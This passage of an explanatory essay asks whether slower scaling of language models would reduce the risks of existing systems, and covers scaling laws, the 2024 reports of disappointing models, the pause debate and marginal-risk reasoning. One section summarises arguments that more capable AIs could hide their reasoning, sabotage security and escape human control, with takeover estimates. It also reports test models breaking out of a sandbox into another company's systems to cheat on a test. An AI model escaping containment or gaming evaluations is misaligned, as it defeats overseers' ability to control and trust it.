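# Would slower scaling of AI models reduce the risks of the systems that already exist?

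## What the question asks, and the answers people give

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, produces text, code or other output by predicting what should come next. For most of the past decade, developers made these models more capable mainly by scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Some researchers expect limits in the current design to shrink the gains from scaling. Others answer that better training methods and heavy investment will keep capability growing, and that existing models are dangerous regardless of what comes next.

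That answer combines two separate claims, which people often treat as one. Someone can believe that progress is about to slow and still expect AI to cause more harm next year than this year. These beliefs are easier to reconcile once you know which parts of a working AI system come from training and which parts people add or change later.

### How developers make a model, and how people use it

Nearly all current language models share a basic design called the transformer. It is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between units. A component called attention lets the network pick out the parts of the input that matter most at a given point, such as the earlier words that determine the meaning of a later one. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs.

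The first and broadest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, gives the example of the phrase "four score and seven", after which a trained model should rate "years" as the most likely next word. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The report estimates that the computing to train one frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, costs about $500 million.

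Post-training comes next and shapes the model's behaviour and skills. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts the weights according to the attempts' scores. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answers, so developers can run huge numbers of attempts without a human grader.

After that the model is ready for inference, which means running it. Its weights stay fixed, but it does better on hard mathematics and science questions when a user or company lets it work through more intermediate steps. This takes more inference compute, often counted in tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes). The *International AI Safety Report* found that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and extra inference compute, and less from model size alone.

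Programmers also build a scaffold around the model, software that gives it tools, memory and a way to work through many steps. In Rescorla's description, the scaffold sends the model the user's request and a list of tools with a description of each. If the model outputs a request for a tool, the scaffold runs the tool and sends back the result, and this repeats until the model produces an ordinary reply. Because each tool comes with a description, programmers can add new tools without retraining the model. Rescorla concludes that existing models will be able to do many new tasks without being improved themselves.

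A halt to frontier training would therefore leave present systems in place, meaning the models that already exist, public or internal, and the tools attached to them. Their weights would stay the same, but people could still give them more computing time and better scaffolds. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can restrict it or switch it off, but nobody can do that with an open-weight model, whose trained weights anyone can download, run and alter.

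### Three causes of a slowdown

"Slowdown" can mean slower growth in training compute or slower growth in capability, and one can happen without the other. Which one happens depends on the cause.

Scaling could slow because the architecture reaches its limit. Developers have long relied on scaling laws, the observation that ten times more training compute brings a predictable improvement. The pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but no theorem guarantees that it will continue, and it concerns technical measures of performance rather than usefulness. If it failed, capability gains could shrink even as companies kept buying chips. Press reports in late 2024 claimed that this had begun. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, worked out four scenarios for the *International AI Safety Report*, and in the lowest of them capability stays largely unchanged until 2030. The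 historical parallel for that scenario is the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed at around 500 knots. Similarly, no OECD scenario has AI systems losing abilities they already have.

Resources could run short instead. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At current rates, the biggest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of electricity, and training sets are already approaching the roughly ten trillion tokens of high-quality text on the public internet. The *International AI Safety Report* judges that the growth can physically continue until about 2030, but treats investors' willingness to pay for it as a major unknown. A shortage would slow compute first. Capability would slow by less, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, at a rate of perhaps threefold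 a year (estimates run from two to six). Together, fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency multiply effective compute by fifteen each year. If compute stopped growing and efficiency gains held up, effective compute would still triple each year, which is about two-fifths of the old pace in orders of magnitude. Efficiency gains would probably slow too, though, because researchers need compute for the experiments that produce them.

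Finally, a company, a group of companies or a government may decide to slow down. OpenAI has paused some of its training more than once in 2026. Such a decision binds only those who take part, and they can reverse it. Its effect also depends heavily on its wording. For example, a ban on large pretraining runs would still allow further post-training of old models, which produced some of the recent gains.

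### The level of risk, its growth, and a way to calculate harm

All three causes affect how fast capability grows. Stopping that growth would not lower the level of harm that present systems do this year.

To compare the two, one needs to know how much of a harm is due to AI, since fraud, break-ins and propaganda existed before language models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, addresses this with marginal risk, the additional risk that a model brings relative to existing technology or some other reference point. Their procedure has six steps: identify the threat and the people behind it, establish the risk that exists anyway, list the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily new defences could meet it, and state the uncertainties. They checked seven published studies of misuse against these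 steps and found six incomplete. The incomplete studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though that doesn't make them wrong.

For a model that already exists, a simple account of yearly harm has three factors:

*extra harm per year = number of attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × damage per success*

The difference in the middle is the model's uplift, or how much more it helps someone than the other means available, such as a web search. For accidents, where nobody is attempting anything, "uses" replaces "attempts" and the chance of a harmful failure replaces the success rate. Defences act on the last two factors by making attempts fail or by limiting the damage when one succeeds.

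In an invented example, criminals attempt some fraud 1,000 times a year. The model raises their success rate from 2% to 5%, so 50 attempts succeed instead of 20, an extra 30. The table shows the number of extra frauds in the next year under different assumptions, which are also invented.

| Next year | Attempts | Success without the model | Success with the model | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
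| Training freezes, nothing else changes | 1,000 | 2% | 5% | 30 |
| Training freezes, attempts double | 2,000 | 2% | 5% | 60 |
| Training freezes, defences halve both success rates | 1,000 | 1% | 2.5% | 15 |
| Training continues, a better model arrives | 1,000 | 2% | 8% | 60 |

The freeze helps here because it prevents the 30 additional successes that the better model would have brought, but it does not reduce the 30 that exist already. Better defences halve those 30, and a surge in attempts doubles them even without a new model.

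The second row depends on an unstated assumption that the newcomers would have tried the fraud anyway. If they tried it only because the model made it cheap or easy, they would have committed no fraud without the model, so all 50 of their successes count as extra and the total becomes 80. This may well be more realistic for harms that used to require skill or patience, and studies that measure only success rates will miss the added attempts.

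Uplift also varies between attackers. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno compares each harmful outcome to a gate at a certain height, and each actor to someone on a ladder that already has some rungs. The rungs are money, expertise, materials and access, and AI can add more of them. It can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges, so an ordinary person remains far below the gate, while a state with a civilian nuclear programme might gain something. For computer attacks, nearly every rung is digital, and a model can supply many of them. A single figure for a model's danger is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whom the model helps, and to do what.

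The formula works best for harms that happen often. For a catastrophe that might happen once or never, the average leaves out most of what matters, and nobody has a record of past attempts from which to estimate a success rate.

### What people have argued

The best-known demand for a slowdown is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 that more than 31,000 people have signed. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. The signatories argued that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. They wanted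 time to develop shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. They said they were not seeking a pause on AI development in general, and they asked researchers to work on making existing systems safer and more accurate. In the table, the pause itself was meant to prevent what the last row describes, and the work done during it was meant to produce what the third row describes.

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots" replied on 31 March. The signatories had cited that paper as evidence of AI's risks, and its writers disliked being associated with the letter. In a statement published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), they argued that AI is already causing harm through the actions of the people and corporations who deploy it. They named the exploitation of workers and the taking of data to build products, the spread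 of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They called for regulation that would make companies disclose their training data and model architectures and hold them responsible for their products' outputs.

They were right on the narrow point, since a ban on training anything beyond GPT-4 would have left GPT-4 in use. But their claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms went too far. The signatories had also asked for watermarking, which the reply itself endorses, as well as auditing and liability for harm that AI causes. Some of the harms the reply lists arise while companies are making models, when they gather data and hire people to label it, so a pause on training would have reduced those harms somewhat. Harm from new training is therefore harder to separate from harm from deployed systems than either side suggested.

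Later that spring, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued that although he expected language models to stall before they could transform the world, it would be a serious mistake to take comfort from this. He thought some other kind of AI would transform the world instead, and that ten or twenty years is ample time for undeveloped or not yet invented techniques to mature. He expected reinforcement learning to play a much more central part in such systems and thought this would make them harder to keep safe. He suspected that if language models were a dead end, a pause on very large training runs would backfire by pushing researchers towards the new algorithms that worried him more.

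Byrnes didn't publish his grounds for expecting the stall because he feared they would help others build the AI he was worried about, so readers can't check that part of his argument. Reinforcement learning has also become far more important in language models since he wrote. In June 2026 he stood by the argument but withdrew the word "plateau". He pointed out that chess programs keep getting better at chess without becoming a threat to anyone, and that language models might likewise keep improving at some things without ever gaining other abilities that matter. His argument concerns AI that doesn't exist yet, so it gives no reason to think present systems are either safe or dangerous. It does give a reason not to conclude that the danger is passing just because scaling is running out.

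The Center for AI Policy's *Slower Scaling Gives Us Barely Enough Time To Invent Safe AI* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion and gives dates. The Center, an advocacy group that lobbied the US Congress, doubted press reports of disappointing models because the laboratories had not disclosed how much data and computing they had used to build them, but it accepted the reports for argument's sake. In that case, it said, superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would most likely arrive in the mid-2030s instead of 2027 or 2028. The Center called this "delay, not cancellation" and urged Congress to use the extra years to pass safety legislation.

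It gave no calculation for the new date, so the shift of about seven years is best read as an illustration. Still, the argument includes a benefit that the table leaves out, which is that delay gives people time to build defences. If they don't use that time, delay only postpones the same risk, and the Center expected the time to be barely enough even with effort.

Rescorla, a computer-security engineer, argues in a July 2026 draft that existing models can mount sophisticated computer attacks, produce convincing fakes and generate sexual images of real people. He rates the safeguards on hosted models as modestly effective, and he thinks determined users will get around them by turning to open-weight models, whose behaviour no provider controls. He also argues that risk would keep growing without further training, because people are far from finished exploring what current models can do and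 malicious users would keep deploying new systems alongside everyone else. His proposals therefore address the consequences of misuse, and include securing the software of hospitals and power grids, proving the origin of genuine media, and controlling the materials for chemical and biological weapons.

Two years earlier, in early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues were less worried about one of these threats. They judged the marginal risk of open models for finding software vulnerabilities to be low, and knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with them. They already considered the risk from faked sexual images substantial, and noted that even if future models had robust safeguards, people would go on misusing those already released. The difference on computer attacks probably owes more to two years of better models than to any dispute over method. That is a point in favour of slowing down,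 because growth in capability can turn a low marginal risk into a high one. Rescorla shows that attackers find models useful but not how large the uplift is, so his survey doesn't supply the middle factor of the formula.

The argument that most favours a slowdown concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In Redwood Research's post *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* (April 2025), Ryan Greenblatt gives three reasons why this risk grows with capability. More capable systems are more likely to be seriously misaligned without anyone noticing, because more of their reasoning may be hidden. People will use them more, with wider permissions and less supervision. They will also be better able to do damage, from quietly sabotaging security to escaping human control.

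Greenblatt roughly estimated this risk, assuming that developers make no special effort against the problem. He put the risk from an AI that triples the speed of AI research at about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI taking over from humanity. His figure rises to 5% for a tenfold speed-up and 25% for an AI just able to automate the research entirely. He calls these guesses very uncertain, but if even their general pattern is right, most of this risk comes from models that nobody had built when he wrote. Slower capability growth would postpone that risk, but not the risk of fraud with a model already on the market.

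Two things qualify that. Greenblatt's second reason is about permissions and supervision, and a company can loosen both for a model it already has. Misaligned behaviour also occurs below the top of his scale, including in present systems. According to Musheno, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get information that would help them cheat on the test. This incident was far short of a takeover.

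### The test for each case

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because people have different harms in mind. It is useful to ask separately, for each harm, whether the risk would be smaller next year if frontier training slowed now.

"Smaller" can mean smaller than the risk today, or smaller than the risk next year if training had continued at full speed. In the invented fraud example, a freeze keeps the risk at today's level (30 extra successes), which is half what it would have been next year without the freeze (60). A campaigner who says the freeze reduces the risk and a sceptic who says it doesn't could therefore both be right, because they are using different comparisons. A freeze makes no difference by either comparison when the people doing the harm rely on a model they already have and would have gained nothing from the next one.

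## The 2024 reports that larger models were disappointing

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that leading AI laboratories were gaining less from larger models than they had hoped. Two years of results since then make the episode a fair test of whether capability improves more slowly when scaling slows.

### What insiders described, and what came next

The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, called Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Days later, in the Reuters article *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, Hu and Tong (2024) cited three people who described delays and disappointing results at the laboratories trying to outdo GPT-4. They listed several causes. Hardware often fails during very large training runs, and researchers may not learn how good a model is until a run of several months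 ends. Power shortages had also hindered some runs, and the laboratories had used up the text that was easy to get.

Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and argued for scaling earlier than most, told Reuters on the record that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. This was a striking admission given his history, but he also had something to gain from it. He had left OpenAI that year to start Safe Superintelligence, which was working on an alternative that he declined to describe. He did not claim that AI progress was over, and said that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." A few days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "there is no wall," which did not strictly contradict Sutskever.

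The laboratories had already chosen to give models more inference compute instead. In September OpenAI had released an early version of o1, a "reasoning model" trained to use it. According to Hu and Tong, OpenAI made o1 by further training a base model like GPT-4. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped it as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker has fixed rules and a clear winner, so that ratio won't carry over to most tasks, but it helps explain why people at OpenAI were cheerful despite the bad news about pretraining. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder predicts a new AI age of discovery* raised the possibility that companies would keep both approaches, with smaller gains from pretraining.

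OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, OpenAI reported scores of 9.3% for the older GPT-4o, 36.7% for GPT-4.5, and 87.3% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. The larger model was clearly better than its predecessor, but a much cheaper model trained with reinforcement learning (RL) easily beat it. OpenAI charged developers thirty times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service within five months.

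GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, says that OpenAI likely used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5. Epoch thought OpenAI could gain more at the time by spending money on post-training a smaller model than on pretraining a larger one, and expected the company to return to larger runs later. GPT-5 was still more capable than GPT-4.5, so training compute at a leading company probably fell for at least one generation while capability rose.

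### What the scaling formula predicts

Whether Orion should have surprised anyone depends on what people had reason to expect. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had published a formula for this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (roughly, weights), and fitted a curve to the results. Researchers call it the Chinchilla formula, after the model that the team then built:

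*L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b*

*L* is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is 0 if that probability was 1, and about 1.95 if it was one in seven.

*E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. For example, many words could follow "she ordered a". *A/N^a* is the penalty for having only *N* parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. *B/D^b* is the penalty for training on only *D* tokens, and it shrinks as the data grows. Hoffmann's team estimated the constants from experiments as 1.69 for *E*, 406.4 for *A*, 410.7 for *B*, and about 0.34 and 0.28 for the exponents *a* and *b*. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163,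 or about 1.94. Scaling can reduce only the last two terms, which are called the reducible loss and total 0.247 here.

Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, so a developer with more compute can choose between a larger model and more data. The best split is the one at which moving a little compute from one to the other no longer lowers the loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) contains the full derivation. If *C* is the compute, the best model size grows in proportion to *C^(b/(a+b))* and the best amount of data in proportion to *C^(a/(a+b))*. With the published exponents, those powers are about 0.45 and 0.55. Ten times the compute should therefore go into a model 2.8 times as large and 3.5 times as much data, and the two penalties change as follows:

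*size penalty: 2.8^(−0.34) ≈ 0.70*

*data penalty: 3.5^(−0.28) ≈ 0.70*

Both fall to 70% of what they were, so the reducible loss falls by about 30%. The result doesn't depend much on the exact constants. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the same formula to a different collection of text and got about 0.353 for both exponents, which implies a cut of 33%. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Epoch AI researchers tried to replicate the original fit and found errors in the published constants, but their corrected values imply a cut of about 34%.

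The next table repeats the step several times. Its costs start from the $500 million that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates for one frontier model, and are calculated with the price of computing held constant.

| Training compute | Cost of the run | Reducible loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | $0.5 billion | 100% |
| 10× | $5 billion | 70% |
| 100× | $50 billion | 49% |
| 1,000× | $500 billion | 35% |

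Each row uses ten times as much compute as the one above and lowers the loss by less. Returns diminish, but no row marks a wall after which extra compute stops helping. A developer who follows this curve stops when the next row costs more than it is worth. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute, and a tenfold increase would lower Chinchilla's total loss only from 1.94 to 1.86.

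This makes the Orion story less surprising. OpenAI had used roughly a hundred times more compute for GPT-4 than for GPT-3, and outside estimates put GPT-4.5 at about ten times GPT-4. On the formula, a hundredfold increase removes 51% of the reducible loss and a tenfold increase removes 30%, so people who expected another leap as large as the earlier one were comparing steps of different sizes. Developers of GPT-3's successors could also make an easy gain, but only once, by training on more data per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on only one or two tokens per parameter, when the Chinchilla rule of thumb is about 20.

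Outsiders can't check whether the largest models fell short of the curve, because companies rarely publish the figures. The curve is also less reliable far from the data used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to small runs and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times more compute. The predictions got worse as the gap widened. A laboratory whose model has a higher loss than predicted may have reached a real limit, or it may have extrapolated too far from its data.

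### Why loss is a poor guide to dangerous skills

Loss is an average over a large sample of text, most of which is unrelated to anything dangerous. Suppose that one token in 10,000 belongs to code for breaking into computers, and that a new model gives the right token there a probability of 90% where the old one gave 1%. The total loss falls by ln(90)/10,000, or about 0.0005. That change would be hard to notice in a loss of 1.94, although the model would have gone from useless to excellent at writing such code. The loss could also fall by far more because a model has become better at predicting the style of football reports.

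Task length also matters, because the ability to complete a long task can appear suddenly while reliability at each step improves gradually. If an attack takes 50 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time.

Post-training weakens the link further, since it can make a model much better at programming without improving its prediction of ordinary text. The 30% figure therefore describes what is needed to improve prediction, and nobody can convert it into an amount of uplift.

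### Data, cost, power and chips

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford project in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years. Its third report came out in November 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the panel's twelve main conclusions. The first is that scaling produced the chief advances of the past five years but is running into limits of data and compute. The panel sees the frontier moving towards reasoning and inference compute. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the panel also expects the next phase to rely on smarter algorithms and smaller models. Constantin's headline is more pessimistic than the report, whose twelfth conclusion is that the next five years should bring as many surprises as the last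 five if the current pace holds.

The data limit is the easiest to put into the Chinchilla formula. A model with 500 billion parameters and ten trillion tokens of training data, about as much high-quality text as the public internet holds, has a size penalty of 0.043 and a data penalty of 0.094. If the developer gets ten times the compute but no new text, all the extra compute has to go into a larger model, and the reducible loss falls by 17% instead of 30%. Even an infinitely large model would cut it by only 31%, because the data penalty would not change.

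Developers can ease this limit. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as having new text, though further repetition helps less and less, and eventually not at all. Developers can also use text written by AI models, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that such synthetic data is still not replacing real data in pretraining. Selecting data better looks more promising. The same survey gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but comparable results on several benchmarks.

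Companies that expect millions of users also worsen the shortage, because they often choose to train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it excludes the cost of running the model afterwards, which is lower for a small model. This practice may partly explain why parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years while training compute has kept rising, although the leading laboratories have stopped publishing their counts.

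The table above shows the cost limit. By Constantin's account, the AI100 panel considers the compute for frontier models too expensive and finds that AI "is not yet paying its way", since its economic effects don't yet appear in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. If investors stop waiting for returns and withdraw funding, a $50 billion run will not happen, whatever improvement the formula predicts. That limit would be financial rather than technical, so the same run could go ahead some years later with cheaper chips.

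Power and chips limit how fast compute can grow. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that the combined peak computing power of all AI chips ever sold grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Training compute for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, the largest run's share of the world's chips would have to nearly double each year, unless runs also became longer. That cannot continue for many years. Local opposition may also slow data centre construction. Constantin reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

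The capacity to run models has grown faster than that. Epoch's index of how many requests the installed chips could serve at once, for models working through long tasks, rose 4.6-fold in the same year. The index measures the hardware's potential, and in a check with one large model, a leading chip reached only about half its calculated speed. Epoch expects slower growth from here, since Nvidia's latest chip generation brought an eightfold gain per chip and the next should bring about 2.2-fold. Even so, the figures fit investor Sonya Huang's 2024 prediction to Reuters that the industry would move from huge pretraining clusters towards computing for inference.

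### The claim that the architecture itself is the limit

Data, money and electricity are in short supply, but people can relieve those shortages. Some critics make the deeper claim that current language model designs lack something that no amount of scaling will supply.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that producing text one token at a time is inherently unreliable. If each token has a small chance *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is *(1 − e)^n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and under 1% for 5,000. He wants systems that learn a model of the physical world and use it to plan. The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

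LeCun's calculation is correct if errors are independent and can't be undone. Reasoning models break the second assumption, because RL rewards them for reaching a right answer by any route, including by noticing a mistake and going back. They now write many thousands of tokens on a single problem and often reach the correct answer. His wider point about the physical world doesn't depend on this calculation, and tests on text and code mostly don't address it.

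The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. He argued that neural networks do well on inputs close to their training examples but fail unpredictably on others, and that they need to be combined with systems that follow explicit rules. Progress did not stall when he said it would. But many current systems run code, query databases and use programs that check mathematical proofs, so part of the progress since then has come from combinations similar to those he recommended.

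François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, designed a test of his doubts, so they are the easiest to check. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, and he argued that language models mostly reapply patterns from their training. His ARC puzzles are easy for people and hard to prepare for by memorising. GPT-4o scored about 5% on the first version in 2024. In December of that year, a month after the reports of disappointing models, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about 76% on it, and Chollet accepted this as a real advance.

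ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so a system has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best frontier model when the test was released, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. The foundation verified all three scores on environments it does not publish.

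Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day, with a scaffold that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparing models over time because it came from the foundation's standard scaffold, which is the same for every company. Both runs used the same model, so training doesn't explain the 37-point difference.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that models of this kind cannot handle new problems, at least problems like these. They are weaker evidence of intelligence as Chollet defines it, because OpenAI could have trained Astra on many similar games, and a system that needs a vast amount of practice to match a person's first attempt is not learning efficiently. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work), and Marcus disputes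 that it is.

Much of this debate is about whether language models will reach human-level intelligence, a question that matters less for present risks than it may seem. A program that learns inefficiently and has no knowledge of the physical world might still be very good at finding software flaws.

### How training gains continued

Much of the progress after 2024 came from RL. In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, examined how much further it could go. He started with two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. One plots the model's AIME score against RL training compute, and the other plots it against inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord could tell from the marks that each axis covered about a hundredfold range.

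Over that range, extra RL compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while extra inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. The slope for RL was roughly half as steep. Because the compute axes are logarithmic, a developer would need 10,000 times the RL compute to go from 20% to 80%, but only 100 times the inference compute. A later OpenAI chart, for o3, is consistent with this, showing the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

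RL had nevertheless been cheap to scale, because it started from almost nothing. Ord gives the example of a company whose RL adds 1% to the cost of pretraining. Doing ten times as much RL raises its total training cost only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the same tenfold step raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, or by a factor of 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point by July 2025. Ord estimated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need about a million times more RL compute, which no company could afford. He concluded that the cheap part of RL scaling was nearly over, and that most further gains from compute would have to come from inference, which users pay for each time they use a model.

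A few charts from one company are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. A percentage on one mathematics test is not a general measure of capability, and Ord's slope describes what more compute achieves with the methods of 2024 and early 2025. Companies can change those methods, for instance by writing better tasks for the model to practise on. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much RL compute went into GPT-6 Astra, so its strong results don't refute Ord. But they do show that large gains could continue for at least another year despite poor returns on RL compute, as he measured them.

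### How much capability grew

A single test can mislead, so Epoch AI combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index, where only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. GPT-4 scores about 126, o1 142, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. The best score rose by about 16 points in the 21 months from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to o1's full release in December 2024, and by about 25 points in the 21 months from then to Astra's release in September 2026. Epoch dates the faster growth to around April 2024, so it began before the reports of disappointing models and continued after them.

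The first conclusion of Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) is also that AI capability "is not plateauing". The report cites a rise in scores from 60% to nearly 100% in one year on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. This is weak support, and the near-perfect score is suspicious, because OpenAI has found flaws in the benchmark. Its audit of 138 of the problems, published in February 2026, found that at least 59% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, and that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training.

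In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam objects more generally that benchmarks favour tidy tasks over messy real work, because a computer has to be able to mark the answers. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI handles much shorter research tasks than benchmark trends suggest, and the gap widens each month. If he is right, a rise of 25 points on Epoch's index overstates how much more useful the models have become. It may overstate the danger less for some kinds of misuse, because a computer attack, like a benchmark, often gives a quick and clear signal of success.

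Staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, reported that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, measured with the company's version of the Epoch index (quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

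The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the details would have given competitors a roadmap. That reason is plausible, but outsiders still can't check the evidence. METR's finding is also consistent with compute being important, since Anthropic's training compute kept growing throughout, and a company with no new chips might have improved much less.

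Investment in AI kept growing after the 2024 reports. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans further. This spending is evidence of what the companies expect, and they may be wrong. Even if they are, the same data centres can run models that already exist. If training stopped tomorrow, much of the new hardware would be free for that purpose, which could increase every kind of use, including attempts at misuse.

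GPT-5 is the most difficult case in this history for anyone designing a slowdown. If Epoch's estimate is right, OpenAI could have built it legally even if governments had reacted to GPT-4.5 by banning any model with more training compute. The limit might have held back later models, but outsiders can't tell by how much while companies keep their training compute secret. To stop GPT-5, the rule would also have had to cover post-training, including that of smaller models.

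## A forecast of what slower compute growth would delay

OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and still got a better model, so it isn't obvious how much a slowdown in compute growth would slow capability growth. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derived an answer from a short economic theory and used it to estimate how many years a slowdown would delay certain AI milestones.

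They measured capability by the time horizon, which Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it succeeds at 50% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR pays experienced professionals to do a set of tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes task difficulty and that a model usually needs far less time than the person did. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and computer security. Kwa's team found that the horizon had doubled about every seven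 months since 2019.

### From compute to the time horizon

The theory has four quantities. *Y* is the 50% time horizon, *C* is the compute that goes into training, and *E* is the compute that researchers spend on experiments. *A* is an algorithmic multiplier for how far better methods stretch the training compute. If new methods give the performance that used to take twice the compute, *A* has doubled. The product *AC* is the effective compute, and the horizon depends on it alone:

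*Y = F(AC)*

The second equation, which Whitfill and colleagues took from the economics of innovation, describes how methods improve:

*dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ*

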